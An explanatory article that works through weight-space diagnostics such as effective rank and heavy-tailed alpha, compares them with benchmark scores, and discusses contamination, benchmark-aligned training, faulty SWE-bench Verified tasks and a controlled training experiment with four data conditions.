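# Can weight statistics track what a model learns in training better than benchmark scores?

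## What do weight statistics measure?

A large language model is a neural network that computes its output using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers mostly judge such models by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A parameter-space diagnostic is instead a number computed from a model's weights, or from how they changed during training, without running the model on a task. Some of these diagnostics are simple, such as how far the weights moved between two points in training. Others use random matrix theory, a branch of mathematics developed largely in nuclear physics.

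Much of the current interest in weight statistics comes from distrust of benchmarks. In *Benchmark Shadows*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on differently composed data and argued that weight statistics give "a more reliable indication of underlying learning behavior" than benchmark scores do. Whether this is true depends partly on what the statistics measure, which is not always clear from their names. Researchers use two definitions of "effective rank", for example, and apply the term to three different objects.

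### Weights, layers and checkpoints

Most of the weights are in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. A matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns turns a list of $n$ numbers (a vector $x$) into a list of $m$ numbers, $Wx$. Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, which stack many nearly identical layers. The text is split into tokens, which are short pieces of words, and the model keeps one vector for each token. Each layer updates these vectors and passes them on.

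A transformer layer has two parts, attention and an MLP, or feed-forward block. Attention moves information between tokens using four matrices, the query, key, value and output projections. The query and key projections produce vectors whose match determines how strongly one token draws on another. The value projection produces the content that moves, and the output projection maps the result back into the token's vector. The MLP then works on each token separately. It widens the vector, applies a nonlinear function and narrows it again. In many recent models the MLP has three matrices, the gate, up and down projections. In *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, Ding (2026) sorts all these matrices into two groups by role. The query and key matrices form one group because they alone set the attention pattern, and the rest form the other.

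Researchers compute the statistics separately for each weight matrix. The model that Zou and colleagues trained has 32 layers with seven such matrices each, so every checkpoint yields 224 values of each statistic. An average over all 224 can stay flat even when a few attention matrices change in unusual ways.

Training changes the weights in many small steps, usually over several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce example answers, which *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls "curated demonstrations". In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, an automatic check or judge scores them, and the training step makes high-scoring answers more likely. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights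 at one point in training. Measuring what changed requires at least two checkpoints, because a single one shows only the final state. The Pythia models, which Ding uses, are unusually helpful here because their developers released checkpoints from step 0, before any training, up to step 143,000.

### How far the weights moved

Take the same matrix at two checkpoints, $W_0$ and $W_1$, and write $\Delta W = W_1 - W_0$ for the update. The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so it treats the matrix as one long vector and gives its length. The relative weight change is then

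$$\frac{\|W_1 - W_0\|_F}{\|W_0\|_F}.$$

A value of 20% means the update's norm is a fifth of the original matrix's norm. Plotting this value for each layer gives an update profile.

Correlation with the starting weights is the ordinary Pearson correlation $r$ between the entries of $W_0$ and the entries of $W_1$ in the same positions. It sounds like a separate piece of evidence, but often it isn't. If the matrix keeps its length and its entries average zero, a line of algebra gives

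$$\frac{\|W_1 - W_0\|_F}{\|W_0\|_F} = \sqrt{2(1-r)}.$$

For two matrices of equal length, a correlation of 0.98 corresponds to a relative change of 20%, and a correlation of zero to about 141%. So if one plot shows a large relative change and another shows a collapsed correlation, both may be showing the same fact. A relative change near 141% means that the matrices are close to unrelated and almost nothing of the original arrangement remains.

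Change variance is supposed to capture how unevenly the changes are spread. Zou and colleagues describe it in words and plot one value per layer, for which the natural formula is the variance of the update's entries,

$$\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i,j}\left(\Delta W_{ij} - \overline{\Delta W}\right)^2,$$

where the bar marks the average change. If every weight rises by the same amount, this is zero. In practice increases and decreases tend to cancel, the average is close to zero, and the formula reduces to the squared length of the update divided by the number of weights. On this reading change variance is largely another measure of size. One would expect it to respond to the learning rate, the setting that fixes how big each training step is.

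### Singular values and two kinds of rank

None of these measures describes the shape of a matrix, which requires its singular values. Any matrix acts on a vector by turning it, stretching it along perpendicular axes, and turning it again. The stretch factors are the singular values, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$, and the list of them is the matrix's spectrum. The rank of a matrix is the number of nonzero singular values, which is the number of independent directions its outputs can take.

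Plain rank is nearly useless for trained networks. As Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, point out, a tiny disturbance can change it, because a singular value of 0.000001 counts as much as a singular value of 50. There are two common replacements. The stable rank divides the sum of the squared singular values by the largest square:

$$\mathrm{sr}(W) = \frac{\|W\|_F^2}{\|W\|_2^2} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

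The effective rank uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is shared out. In 2007 Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, turned the singular values into shares and took the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \mathrm{erank}(W) = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

The stable rank and the effective rank both lie between 1 and the ordinary rank. Both equal 1 when only one singular value is nonzero, and both equal the ordinary rank when all the nonzero singular values are the same. Multiplying the matrix by a constant changes neither. In other cases they can differ a lot. Ipsen and Saibaba give the example of a matrix whose singular values are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. As the matrix grows, its effective rank approaches 4, while its stable rank never exceeds 4/3. *ER-LoRA* (2025), a paper on adapting vision models, notes that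 the stable rank never exceeds the effective rank. Ipsen and Saibaba also mention that some authors call the stable rank the "effective rank", so two papers can correctly report different effective ranks for the same weights. From here on, effective rank means the entropy version.

The delta effective rank is simply the difference between two checkpoints:

$$\Delta\mathrm{erank} = \mathrm{erank}(W_1) - \mathrm{erank}(W_0).$$

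Zou and colleagues rely heavily on this difference. When a model's weights change but the difference stays near zero in every layer, they call this "spectral inertness" and take it as a sign of limited learning.

### Alpha and the 2 to 6 range

Alpha comes instead from random matrix theory. Suppose the entries of an $N \times M$ matrix $W$ (with $N \ge M$) are independent Gaussian random numbers of variance $s^2$. The eigenvalues of $X = W^\top W / N$ are the squared singular values of $W$ divided by $N$. For large matrices, their histogram approaches the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, a hump with sharp edges at $s^2(1 \pm \sqrt{M/N})^2$. An untrained network has matrices of this kind, so any eigenvalues that later appear outside the hump must come from training.

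Martin and Mahoney (2019) looked for such departures in *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*. They retrained LeNet5, a digit recogniser designed in 1998, and examined a layer with 500 eigenvalues. Most still sat in the random hump, which ended at about 3.5, but a handful lay beyond it, the largest near 25. In AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, no hump fitted the layer they show, and the large eigenvalues trailed off slowly in a heavy tail. Martin and Mahoney interpreted the tail as a trace of correlations that the layer had learned from its data. Regularisation usually means anything that keeps a network from merely memorising its examples. Because this structure appeared even without any explicit device for that purpose, they called the idea heavy-tailed self-regularisation. In a small version of AlexNet, cutting the batch size (the number of examples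 per training step) from 500 to 2 changed the spectra from random-looking to heavy-tailed, and test accuracy rose as well. This shows that the spectra and accuracy changed together as one training setting varied, but not that the heavy tail caused the higher accuracy.

Alpha puts a number on the tail. Above some starting point $\lambda_{\min}$, the density of eigenvalues should follow a power law,

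$$\rho(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}, \qquad \lambda \ge \lambda_{\min},$$

and a smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. Martin and Mahoney's open-source tool, WeightWatcher, does the fitting. It computes the singular values of a matrix, squares them, and tries many possible starting points for the tail. For a plain power law with $n$ eigenvalues above the starting point, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

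$$\hat\alpha = 1 + \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min})}.$$

The tool keeps the starting point that minimizes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the fitted curve and the real cumulative distribution. It uses no input data. The sample output on the package's PyPI page, *Analyze weight matrices of Deep Neural Networks*, lists alpha, the stable rank and several norms. The tool can also compute distances between two models.

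Unlike the ranks, alpha is an estimate, and it can be unreliable. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, say that the fitting method works very well for exponents between 2 and 4 but is imprecise outside that range, especially for larger values. Martin and Hinrichs (2025), in *SETOL*, show a layer of an image network where two different starting points for the tail fit almost equally well but give different slopes. They also suspect that one group who found no power laws in network weights had failed to fit the exponent and the starting point together. Ding notes that the Marchenko–Pastur hump of an untrained matrix has bounded support, so there is no tail for a power law to describe. Even if software outputs an alpha for the first steps of training, the value is therefore hard to interpret.

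The 2 to 6 range comes from the theory of random matrices whose individual entries are heavy-tailed. Such matrices fall into classes, and the middle class corresponds to fitted exponents between 2 and 6. Trained weights do not really belong to this class because their individual entries are not heavy-tailed, and Martin and Hinrichs say they use these random matrices as a guide. The support for the range comes from observation. Martin and Hinrichs report that 80 to 90% of layers in large, well-trained models fall inside it, and that values below 2 are rare in the best models. They regard $\alpha = 2$ as ideal and anything lower as a possible sign of overfitting. Slides from Calculation Consulting, Martin's company, give a working rule that good layers have an alpha in [2, 6] and a good fit. Zou and colleagues go further and label 2 the "overfit boundary" and 6 the "underfit boundary".

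Those labels are less settled than they sound. Early work on a few image networks put nearly all exponents between 1.5 and 5. A range that describes most layers of successful models is a reasonable starting point, but it was based on models that people already considered good, and whether falling outside it predicts a problem has to be tested separately.

### One matrix, worked through

Effective rank and stable rank can give very different counts of the significant directions in the same matrix. Let $W = \mathrm{diag}(4, 2, 1, 1)$, the four-by-four matrix with those numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its singular values are 4, 2, 1 and 1, and their shares of the total are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy of the shares is $1.75 \ln 2$, so the effective rank is $2^{1.75} \approx 3.36$. The stable rank is only $(16 + 4 + 1 + 1)/16 = 1.375$.

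Now swap the first two rows:

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 4 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The swap changes four entries, by −4, 2, 4 and −2. The update has length $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.32$ against $\sqrt{22} \approx 4.69$ for the original, a relative change of 135%. The singular values are still 4, 2, 1 and 1, because swapping rows only relabels the outputs. Roy and Vetterli proved more generally that multiplying by any matrix that rotates or reflects without stretching leaves the effective rank unchanged. A contrasting example keeps the rows in place and doubles the largest entry from 4 to 8.

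| | Original | First two rows swapped | Largest entry doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 8, 2, 1, 1 |
| Relative weight change | – | 135% | 85% |
| Correlation with original | 1 | −0.11 | 0.97 |
| Change variance | – | 2.5 | 0.94 |
| Stable rank | 1.375 | 1.375 | 1.09 |
| Effective rank | 3.36 | 3.36 | 2.67 |
| Delta effective rank | – | 0 | −0.69 |

The smaller movement changes the rank more. Four eigenvalues are far too few to fit an alpha, but the swap would not change alpha either, because alpha depends only on the singular values.

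How the swap affects the network depends on the next layer. If nothing else changes, signals that used to leave by the first output now leave by the second, the next layer receives them in the wrong places, and the model may well be broken. If the next layer's columns are swapped to match, the network computes exactly what it did before. The delta effective rank is zero in both cases. Because a zero rules out only a change in the distribution of stretch factors, spectral inertness is a weaker finding than the phrase suggests.

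Something similar happens in real training. Ding compared the trained weights of five Pythia models with their step-0 checkpoints and found that the feed-forward and attention-output matrices had moved far and changed direction, while the statistical shape of their entries had changed little. A summary of a matrix can therefore stay nearly the same even when the matrix changes a lot. Ding's statistic describes the sizes of individual weights, not the singular values, so it doesn't measure effective rank.

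### Weights, updates and activations

So far "rank" has meant the rank of a weight matrix. Papers on training also discuss the rank of an update and of a layer's activations, and the three are easy to confuse.

The rank of an update is the rank of $\Delta W$. In the row swap, $\Delta W$ has two nonzero rows, and one is the negative of the other, so its rank is 1. The delta effective rank is 0, because $\mathrm{erank}(W_1 - W_0)$ and $\mathrm{erank}(W_1) - \mathrm{erank}(W_0)$ are different quantities. Low-rank adaptation, a popular way to fine-tune with fewer resources, relies on this difference. It freezes $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product $BA$ is the update, which caps the update's rank at a small number $r$. The sum $W + BA$ can still have full rank. *ER-LoRA* accordingly plots the singular values of a model's frozen weights and those of its fine-tuning update separately.

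Activations, also called a model's representations, are the vectors a layer outputs when the model processes inputs. To measure their effective rank, one runs a set of inputs through the network, stacks the resulting vectors as the rows of a matrix $H$, subtracts each column's average from its entries, and computes the effective rank of $H^\top H / |S|$, where $|S|$ is the number of inputs. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) computes effective rank separately for weights, gradients (the directions in which the training loss rises fastest), and activations. The effective rank of weights can be computed from the checkpoint alone, but that of activations also requires input data and depends on which inputs are used.

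The effective rank of a matrix's outputs depends on its inputs as well as its weights. The toy matrix $\mathrm{diag}(4,2,1,1)$ has effective rank 3.36. If its inputs vary only in their first coordinate, its outputs vary along one line and have effective rank 1. If its inputs vary independently in all four coordinates, with spreads of 1/4, 1/2, 1 and 1, the matrix stretches them to equal spreads, and the outputs have effective rank 4. A matrix's effective rank, unlike its ordinary rank, is therefore not an upper limit on the number of directions in which its outputs can vary.

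Weights and activations also differ in rank in real models. *Adaptive Feature-based Low-Rank Compression of Large Language Models via Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports that current language models have high-rank weights but low-rank activations, and the survey *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (2025) cites the same pattern in earlier work on transformers. Engineers use this difference to compress models, since reducing the rank of the weight matrices directly does a lot of damage, while some directions in the activations can be removed with little harm.

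Descriptions of the weight version often omit this. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) claims only what the formula supports, which is how a matrix's energy is spread over its singular components. *AROMA* (2025) goes further and takes the effective rank of a weight matrix to indicate how many effective feature transformations the layer has learned. Zou and colleagues say that delta effective rank captures changes in "representational dimensionality", and they describe models with flat readings as having kept their representational geometry. That may be true of those models, but the statistic doesn't use any inputs, so checking this would require measuring activations.

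### Why use them in place of scores?

The case for weight statistics starts from the fact that developers can deliberately raise benchmark scores. They know which benchmarks customers and journalists look at, and they can choose training data that resembles the tests without copying a single question. After enough of this, the score partly measures how much effort developers put into raising it. Hardly anyone chooses data to change a weight statistic such as the effective rank of a value projection. Zou and colleagues conclude that weight statistics are a more reliable guide than benchmarks to what a model is learning because they are "difficult to optimize directly".

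Developers do not usually seem to train for these statistics, though there are some exceptions. Martin and Hinrichs mention methods that use alpha to set learning rates layer by layer. It is less obvious that the statistics are hard to train for. Ordinary rank is always a whole number, so it gives an optimiser no useful gradient. Roy and Vetterli introduced the effective rank because they wanted a smooth version that an optimiser could reduce.

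Even if both claims hold, they don't show that weight statistics measure learning. Nobody trains for the sum of all a model's weights either, and no one proposes to judge models by it. Being free from gaming helps only if a measure already carries information about learning. The argument therefore also needs evidence that effective rank, alpha and the other statistics change when a model learns in a narrower or broader way, and that they do so more dependably than the benchmark scores they are meant to correct.

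## Why can a benchmark score rise without broader learning?

A benchmark tests a model on a sample of questions. MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, uses multiple-choice exam questions. Hardly anyone needs those particular questions answered, but people care about the score because they expect a model that does well on MMLU to do well on other questions too, and to some extent in real work. The score can rise without any of that improving. The model may have seen the test questions or practised on a lot of similar material. Its developers may have tried many versions and kept the one that scored best. Some test questions are also faulty, so passing them takes something other than ability.

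### Test questions in the training data

Contamination means a benchmark's questions have ended up in a model's training data. This easily happens by accident, since developers train on huge amounts of web text and many benchmarks are on the web.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues trained small language models from scratch, with 34 to 344 million weights, and deliberately mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of a test of 5,000 competition mathematics problems into the training text. With up to 10 copies, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero. The models had memorised solutions and learned no usable mathematics from them. Models this small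 can barely do competition mathematics anyway, so the experiment doesn't show how memory and real skill combine in a larger model.

Contamination can also raise a larger model's scores a lot. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two fine-tuned versions of a model with 7 billion weights. One was trained on 15,000 clean examples, and the other on about 13,700 examples that included three copies of six benchmarks. The contaminated version averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, while the clean version averaged 42.5%. On one of the mathematics tests, the contaminated version beat a version trained on 1.2 million clean examples.

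Contamination has also been found in recent public models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a check on four base models, which have only been pretrained. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, though none of this was in the input. One reproduced a typo from the original. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question as wrong.

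| Base model | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong | Share of HumanEval (a coding test) leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 | 9.1% |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 | 6.7% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 | 73.8% |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 | 96.3% |

After the correction, ERNIE falls from first place to last. The correction probably lowers its score too much, because ERNIE could have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. The check also misses leaked questions that a model remembers only loosely. The true ranking is therefore uncertain, but memorization clearly contributed a lot to the original one.

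### Training data shaped like the test

If a benchmark has multiple-choice questions, developers can add thousands of other multiple-choice questions to the training data. Such benchmark-aligned data is common. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) list several models whose developers put question-and-answer material into pretraining or rewrote ordinary text to look more like it. They call this "training on the test task" and don't consider it cheating, but they think it makes scores hard to compare.

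To measure the effect, they split 56 base models into those trained before and after November 2023, when technical reports began to mention these practices. With the same pretraining compute, the newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Then they fine-tuned all the models on the same task-related data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 worked mathematics problems for GSM8K. The gap shrank to half a point on both tests.

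That comparison alone can't prove the cause, since newer models differ from older ones in many ways. So the researchers ran a controlled version using only older models, fine-tuning copies on the task-related data and leaving the originals unchanged. The copies gained 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. When both groups then got further training of the same kind, the difference fell to 0.6 points.

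Some of this gain may be real learning, since a model trained on 600,000 mathematics problems could have learned some mathematics. For multiple-choice tests, though, much of the gain seems to come from familiarity with the format. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, are usually scored by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the text, and the newer models had no significant lead under that method. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models had a large lead because they were better at picking a letter, not because they knew more of the answers.

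Scores on reasoning tests can also rise because a model has become familiar with the task. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, studied models that other groups had fine-tuned for mathematics, with an average reported gain of 27 points over the base model. They gave every model, including the base model, a short round of reinforcement learning on the test's questions. This training rewarded a model for agreeing with its own most common answer, and used no answer key apart from one example with its answer. It removed most of the gap between the fine-tuned models and the base model, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's outputs, kept its lead. Some fine-tuning therefore does teach more than familiarity with the task, but the original scores aren't enough to identify which.

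### Choosing by score

Even with clean data, picking the best of many runs inflates the result. Suppose a test has 500 questions and a developer trains 20 versions of a model, each with an independent 70% chance of getting any question right. By luck alone their scores will vary, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 2.0\%.$$

The best of 20 versions will on average score about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, or nearly 74%. If the developer reports that version, the score rises by almost 4 points even though the model hasn't improved. Real versions of a model tend to fail on the same questions, so the effect is usually smaller. Testing the chosen version on a new set of questions would remove the effect.

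New questions of the same kind don't help when developers use benchmark scores to choose the training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues mention that the makers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures through extensive benchmark trials. A model trained on the chosen mixture may really be better at that type of question, but no better at anything else. Developers can also choose how to run the test. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that a score also depends on the test software and on how much effort goes into getting a good answer out of the model, and that reports often omit these details.

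### Faulty questions and the end of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests programming using real problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and writes a change. Hidden tests then check that the change fixes the problem without breaking anything else. Many tasks in the original 2023 version were unfair, so OpenAI had experts review 1,699 tasks and published the best 500 in 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on this version became standard in announcements of new models.

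In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers stop too. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It picked the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

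They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a detail that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three. The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

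OpenAI audited tasks that models often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But 82 tasks are already 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and the audit left 362 tasks unchecked. If those 82 were impossible to pass without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%, less than 3 points above the record at the time.

Some models had been trained on information about the tasks that the descriptions didn't include. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description didn't ask for, yet the model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which release of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models on every task: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the answers and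 15 turns to elicit them, and a judge model checked that its prompts hadn't revealed too much. For some tasks, each of the three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of it. Claude reproduced a comment from the code word for word, and Gemini needed only the task's ID. OpenAI gives examples but no count, so it is unclear how much this information raised the scores.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimated that about 30% of those tasks were also broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too weak, so incomplete repairs passed. Even a sound test may check less than a user wants. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into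 main* (2026), four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes and would have rejected many that had passed the benchmark's tests.

### How much of this is Goodhart's law?

The usual explanation for problems with benchmarks is Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The law fits some of these cases better than others.

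Choosing runs by benchmark score is the clearest case of treating the score as a target. Using benchmark-aligned data is another case when developers add the data to raise the score. Accidental contamination can happen without anyone targeting the score, although a developer who benefits from a high score has little reason to look for leaks. Faulty questions are in the benchmark from the start, but competition makes them matter more, because once models can solve all the sound tasks, they can gain points only on the faulty ones.

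Contamination can affect weight statistics too, even if nobody aims at them, since a model that memorises test questions stores them in its weights.

### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks have a large advantage over any number computed from weights because they test whether the model can do something. A model that passes sound tests on a programming task has written working code, so nobody has to work out what the result means for behaviour.

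Moritz Hardt, one of the researchers behind the study of training on the test task, argues for keeping benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026) summed up his view of them as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". In an essay for his institute, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he accepts most of the usual complaints. Under statistical theory, test sets should be locked away, but researchers put theirs online and competed over them for years. The field still made progress, and Hardt's explanation is that rankings carry over from one dataset to another even though absolute scores don't.

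His best evidence comes from image recognition. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built the dataset in *ImageNot* to match the size of ImageNet, the field's main benchmark, but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. When they trained the important ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

Some evidence from language models supports this too. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 public models on four benchmarks, using the original questions and then reworded ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method can detect contamination. In models deliberately trained on test questions, it found an average inflation of 18.7 points, and one such model dropped 10 places on GSM8K when the questions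 changed. Xiao and Cheng conclude that most public models gain about equally from contamination, so their scores rise but their order barely changes.

This is reassuring about the models studied, mostly from the generation of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5. The ERNIE result suggests that newer models may differ much more from one another. Rewording the questions also can't correct for benchmark-aligned data, because a model that has practised on thousands of similar questions will do just as well on the reworded version, so its advantage appears in both rankings.

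Hardt agrees that rankings of language models are less stable than those of the ImageNet era. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) compared how 24 benchmarks rank 61 models. Agreement between benchmarks averaged 0.52 on Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order 76% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. Even among mathematics tests, the average tau was only 0.55.

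To correct for this, they fine-tune each model on the benchmark's own training questions before testing it, so that no model wins merely because its developers had prepared it better. Average agreement rose to 0.76, which means that 88% of pairs were in the same order. However, the result describes what a model could do after this preparation, while a user gets the model as it is. The method also requires suitable training questions and the ability to fine-tune the model, though Wang and Heckel's version largely avoids the need for training questions.

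Developers can also keep tests private or replace the questions regularly, two responses to contamination described in *FictionalQA* (2025). Keeping tests private makes leaks less likely, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the questions. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) criticizes AI companies for now advertising scores on internal tests that nobody else can examine, and wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, including any unstated requirements in its tests.

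### What would a better measure have to do?

Suppose two training runs end with the same benchmark score, one because the model learned the subject and the other because it had seen the questions. A better measure would differ between the two, in a direction that researchers had predicted. Researchers would also have to define broader learning. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of how well benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, recommends defining the phenomenon first and then measuring only that. A reasonable definition here is performance on tasks not used to choose the training data or the final model. To validate the measure, researchers would then test whether it predicts that performance for models not used to develop it.

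A weight statistic would also have to improve on existing ways of correcting benchmark scores, since it adds little if it only confirms what a reworded test would show. Changing the numbers in a mathematics problem exposes memorised answers, and fine-tuning all models identically before comparing them removes much of the advantage that some gained from practice. Both methods require running the model, but they use far less compute than pretraining.

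This is hard to test on ordinary models because outsiders rarely know what was in the training data. Researchers need training runs in which they choose the data themselves, as Zou and colleagues did with their artificial data conditions.

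## What did the controlled training experiment find?

Zou and colleagues trained the same small language model, with 0.6 billion weights, four times, changing either the data or the learning rate. Each run used 1.2 trillion tokens over about 72,000 training steps. Because the researchers chose the data, the runs can show whether weight statistics respond to narrower data. Zou and colleagues also compare models released by different companies, but those models differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters.

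### The four runs

Condition A, the baseline, uses broad data and a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate smoothly during training. Condition B uses the same data, but its learning rate doesn't decay. Zou and colleagues include B to separate the effects of data from those of training settings. They label B "large-LR-no-decay" in one plot, so its learning rate may also have been higher from the start.

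Conditions C and D use narrower data for the first 36,000 steps and then switch to the same broad data as A. In C, the model trains on a tenth of the early data, repeated ten times. In D, a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, rewrites the early data into more common forms. It is instructed to put ordinary text into very simple words and sentences, convert code to JavaScript, and copy exercises unchanged.

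Zou and colleagues think developers who aim at benchmarks narrow their data by repeating the same patterns more often, which C imitates, and by dropping unusual material, which D imitates. Switching back to broad data halfway through training lets them check whether a narrow start has a lasting effect.

D mainly tests what happens when a model starts training on simplified text. It is not very close to real benchmark preparation, and Zou and colleagues say that neither condition is meant to reconstruct a real dataset. D leaves the exercises unchanged, although they are the part of the data most like benchmark questions. Converting code to JavaScript would not obviously help a model on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks all come from Python projects.

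### Alpha in the four runs

The main result is the share of the model's 224 weight matrices whose alpha lies between 2 and 6, the range said to mark a well-trained layer. Each percentage Zou and colleagues give matches a whole number of matrices, shown here in brackets.

| Condition | Step 2,000 | Step 20,000 | Step 40,000 | Step 60,000 | Step 72,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: broad data | 60.7% (136) | 81.7% (183) | 79.0% (177) | 79.5% (178) | 78.6% (176) |
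| B: same data, no decay | 62.1% (139) | 57.6% (129) | 57.6% (129) | 61.2% (137) | 61.2% (137) |
| C: repeated early data | 58.9% (132) | 79.9% (179) | 81.7% (183) | 80.4% (180) | 81.3% (182) |
| D: simplified early data | 61.2% (137) | 77.2% (173) | 78.1% (175) | 77.7% (174) | 77.2% (173) |

Zou and colleagues say that A is stable, B is stuck, C starts badly but recovers, and D keeps a gap even after the return to broad data. Their explanation is that repetition only changes how often the model sees each pattern, so later training can correct it. Simplification removes rare words and structures during early training, which they think is harder to undo.

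Zou and colleagues find more support in individual layers. In A, the alphas of the value projections vary smoothly with depth. In C and D they are more uneven, especially in deeper layers. By the end of training, C looks much like A again, but D still has raised alphas in the upper layers. The MLP matrices differ much less between conditions. They also report that delta effective rank changes smoothly across layers in A, somewhat less smoothly in C, and sharply in some of D's deeper layers.

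Zou and colleagues use these results to propose three levels of diagnostics. Summaries of the whole model, such as the share of alphas in range, give a rough view of its condition. Layer-by-layer values can reveal problems that don't show up in the summaries. Measures of change between checkpoints, such as delta effective rank, are supposed to help separate the effects of data from those of the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. The researchers suggest tracking all three during training, so that developers can change a bad data mixture before it affects benchmark scores.

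### A gap of three matrices

D finishes with 173 matrices in range and A with 176, a gap that Zou and colleagues treat as a lasting effect of lost diversity. C finishes with 182, six more than A, so by the same reasoning, repeating a tenth of the early data ten times would have improved the model. They instead describe C as having returned to the baseline.

A's own count also moves by more than three, falling from 183 to 177 between steps 20,000 and 40,000, although its data stays equally broad. Zou and colleagues colour a share green if it is at least 78%. This makes A and D look different at the end, but D is only two matrices below that threshold.

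The timing doesn't fit their account well either. C's count of matrices in range rose from 132 to 179 by step 20,000, while C was still training on repeated data, so nearly all of its rise came before the broad data returned. The counts for A and D also rose steeply over that period. D was furthest behind A at step 20,000, by ten matrices. By step 40,000, soon after the switch, the gap was down to two, which is small enough to be chance. It narrowed mostly because A's count fell.

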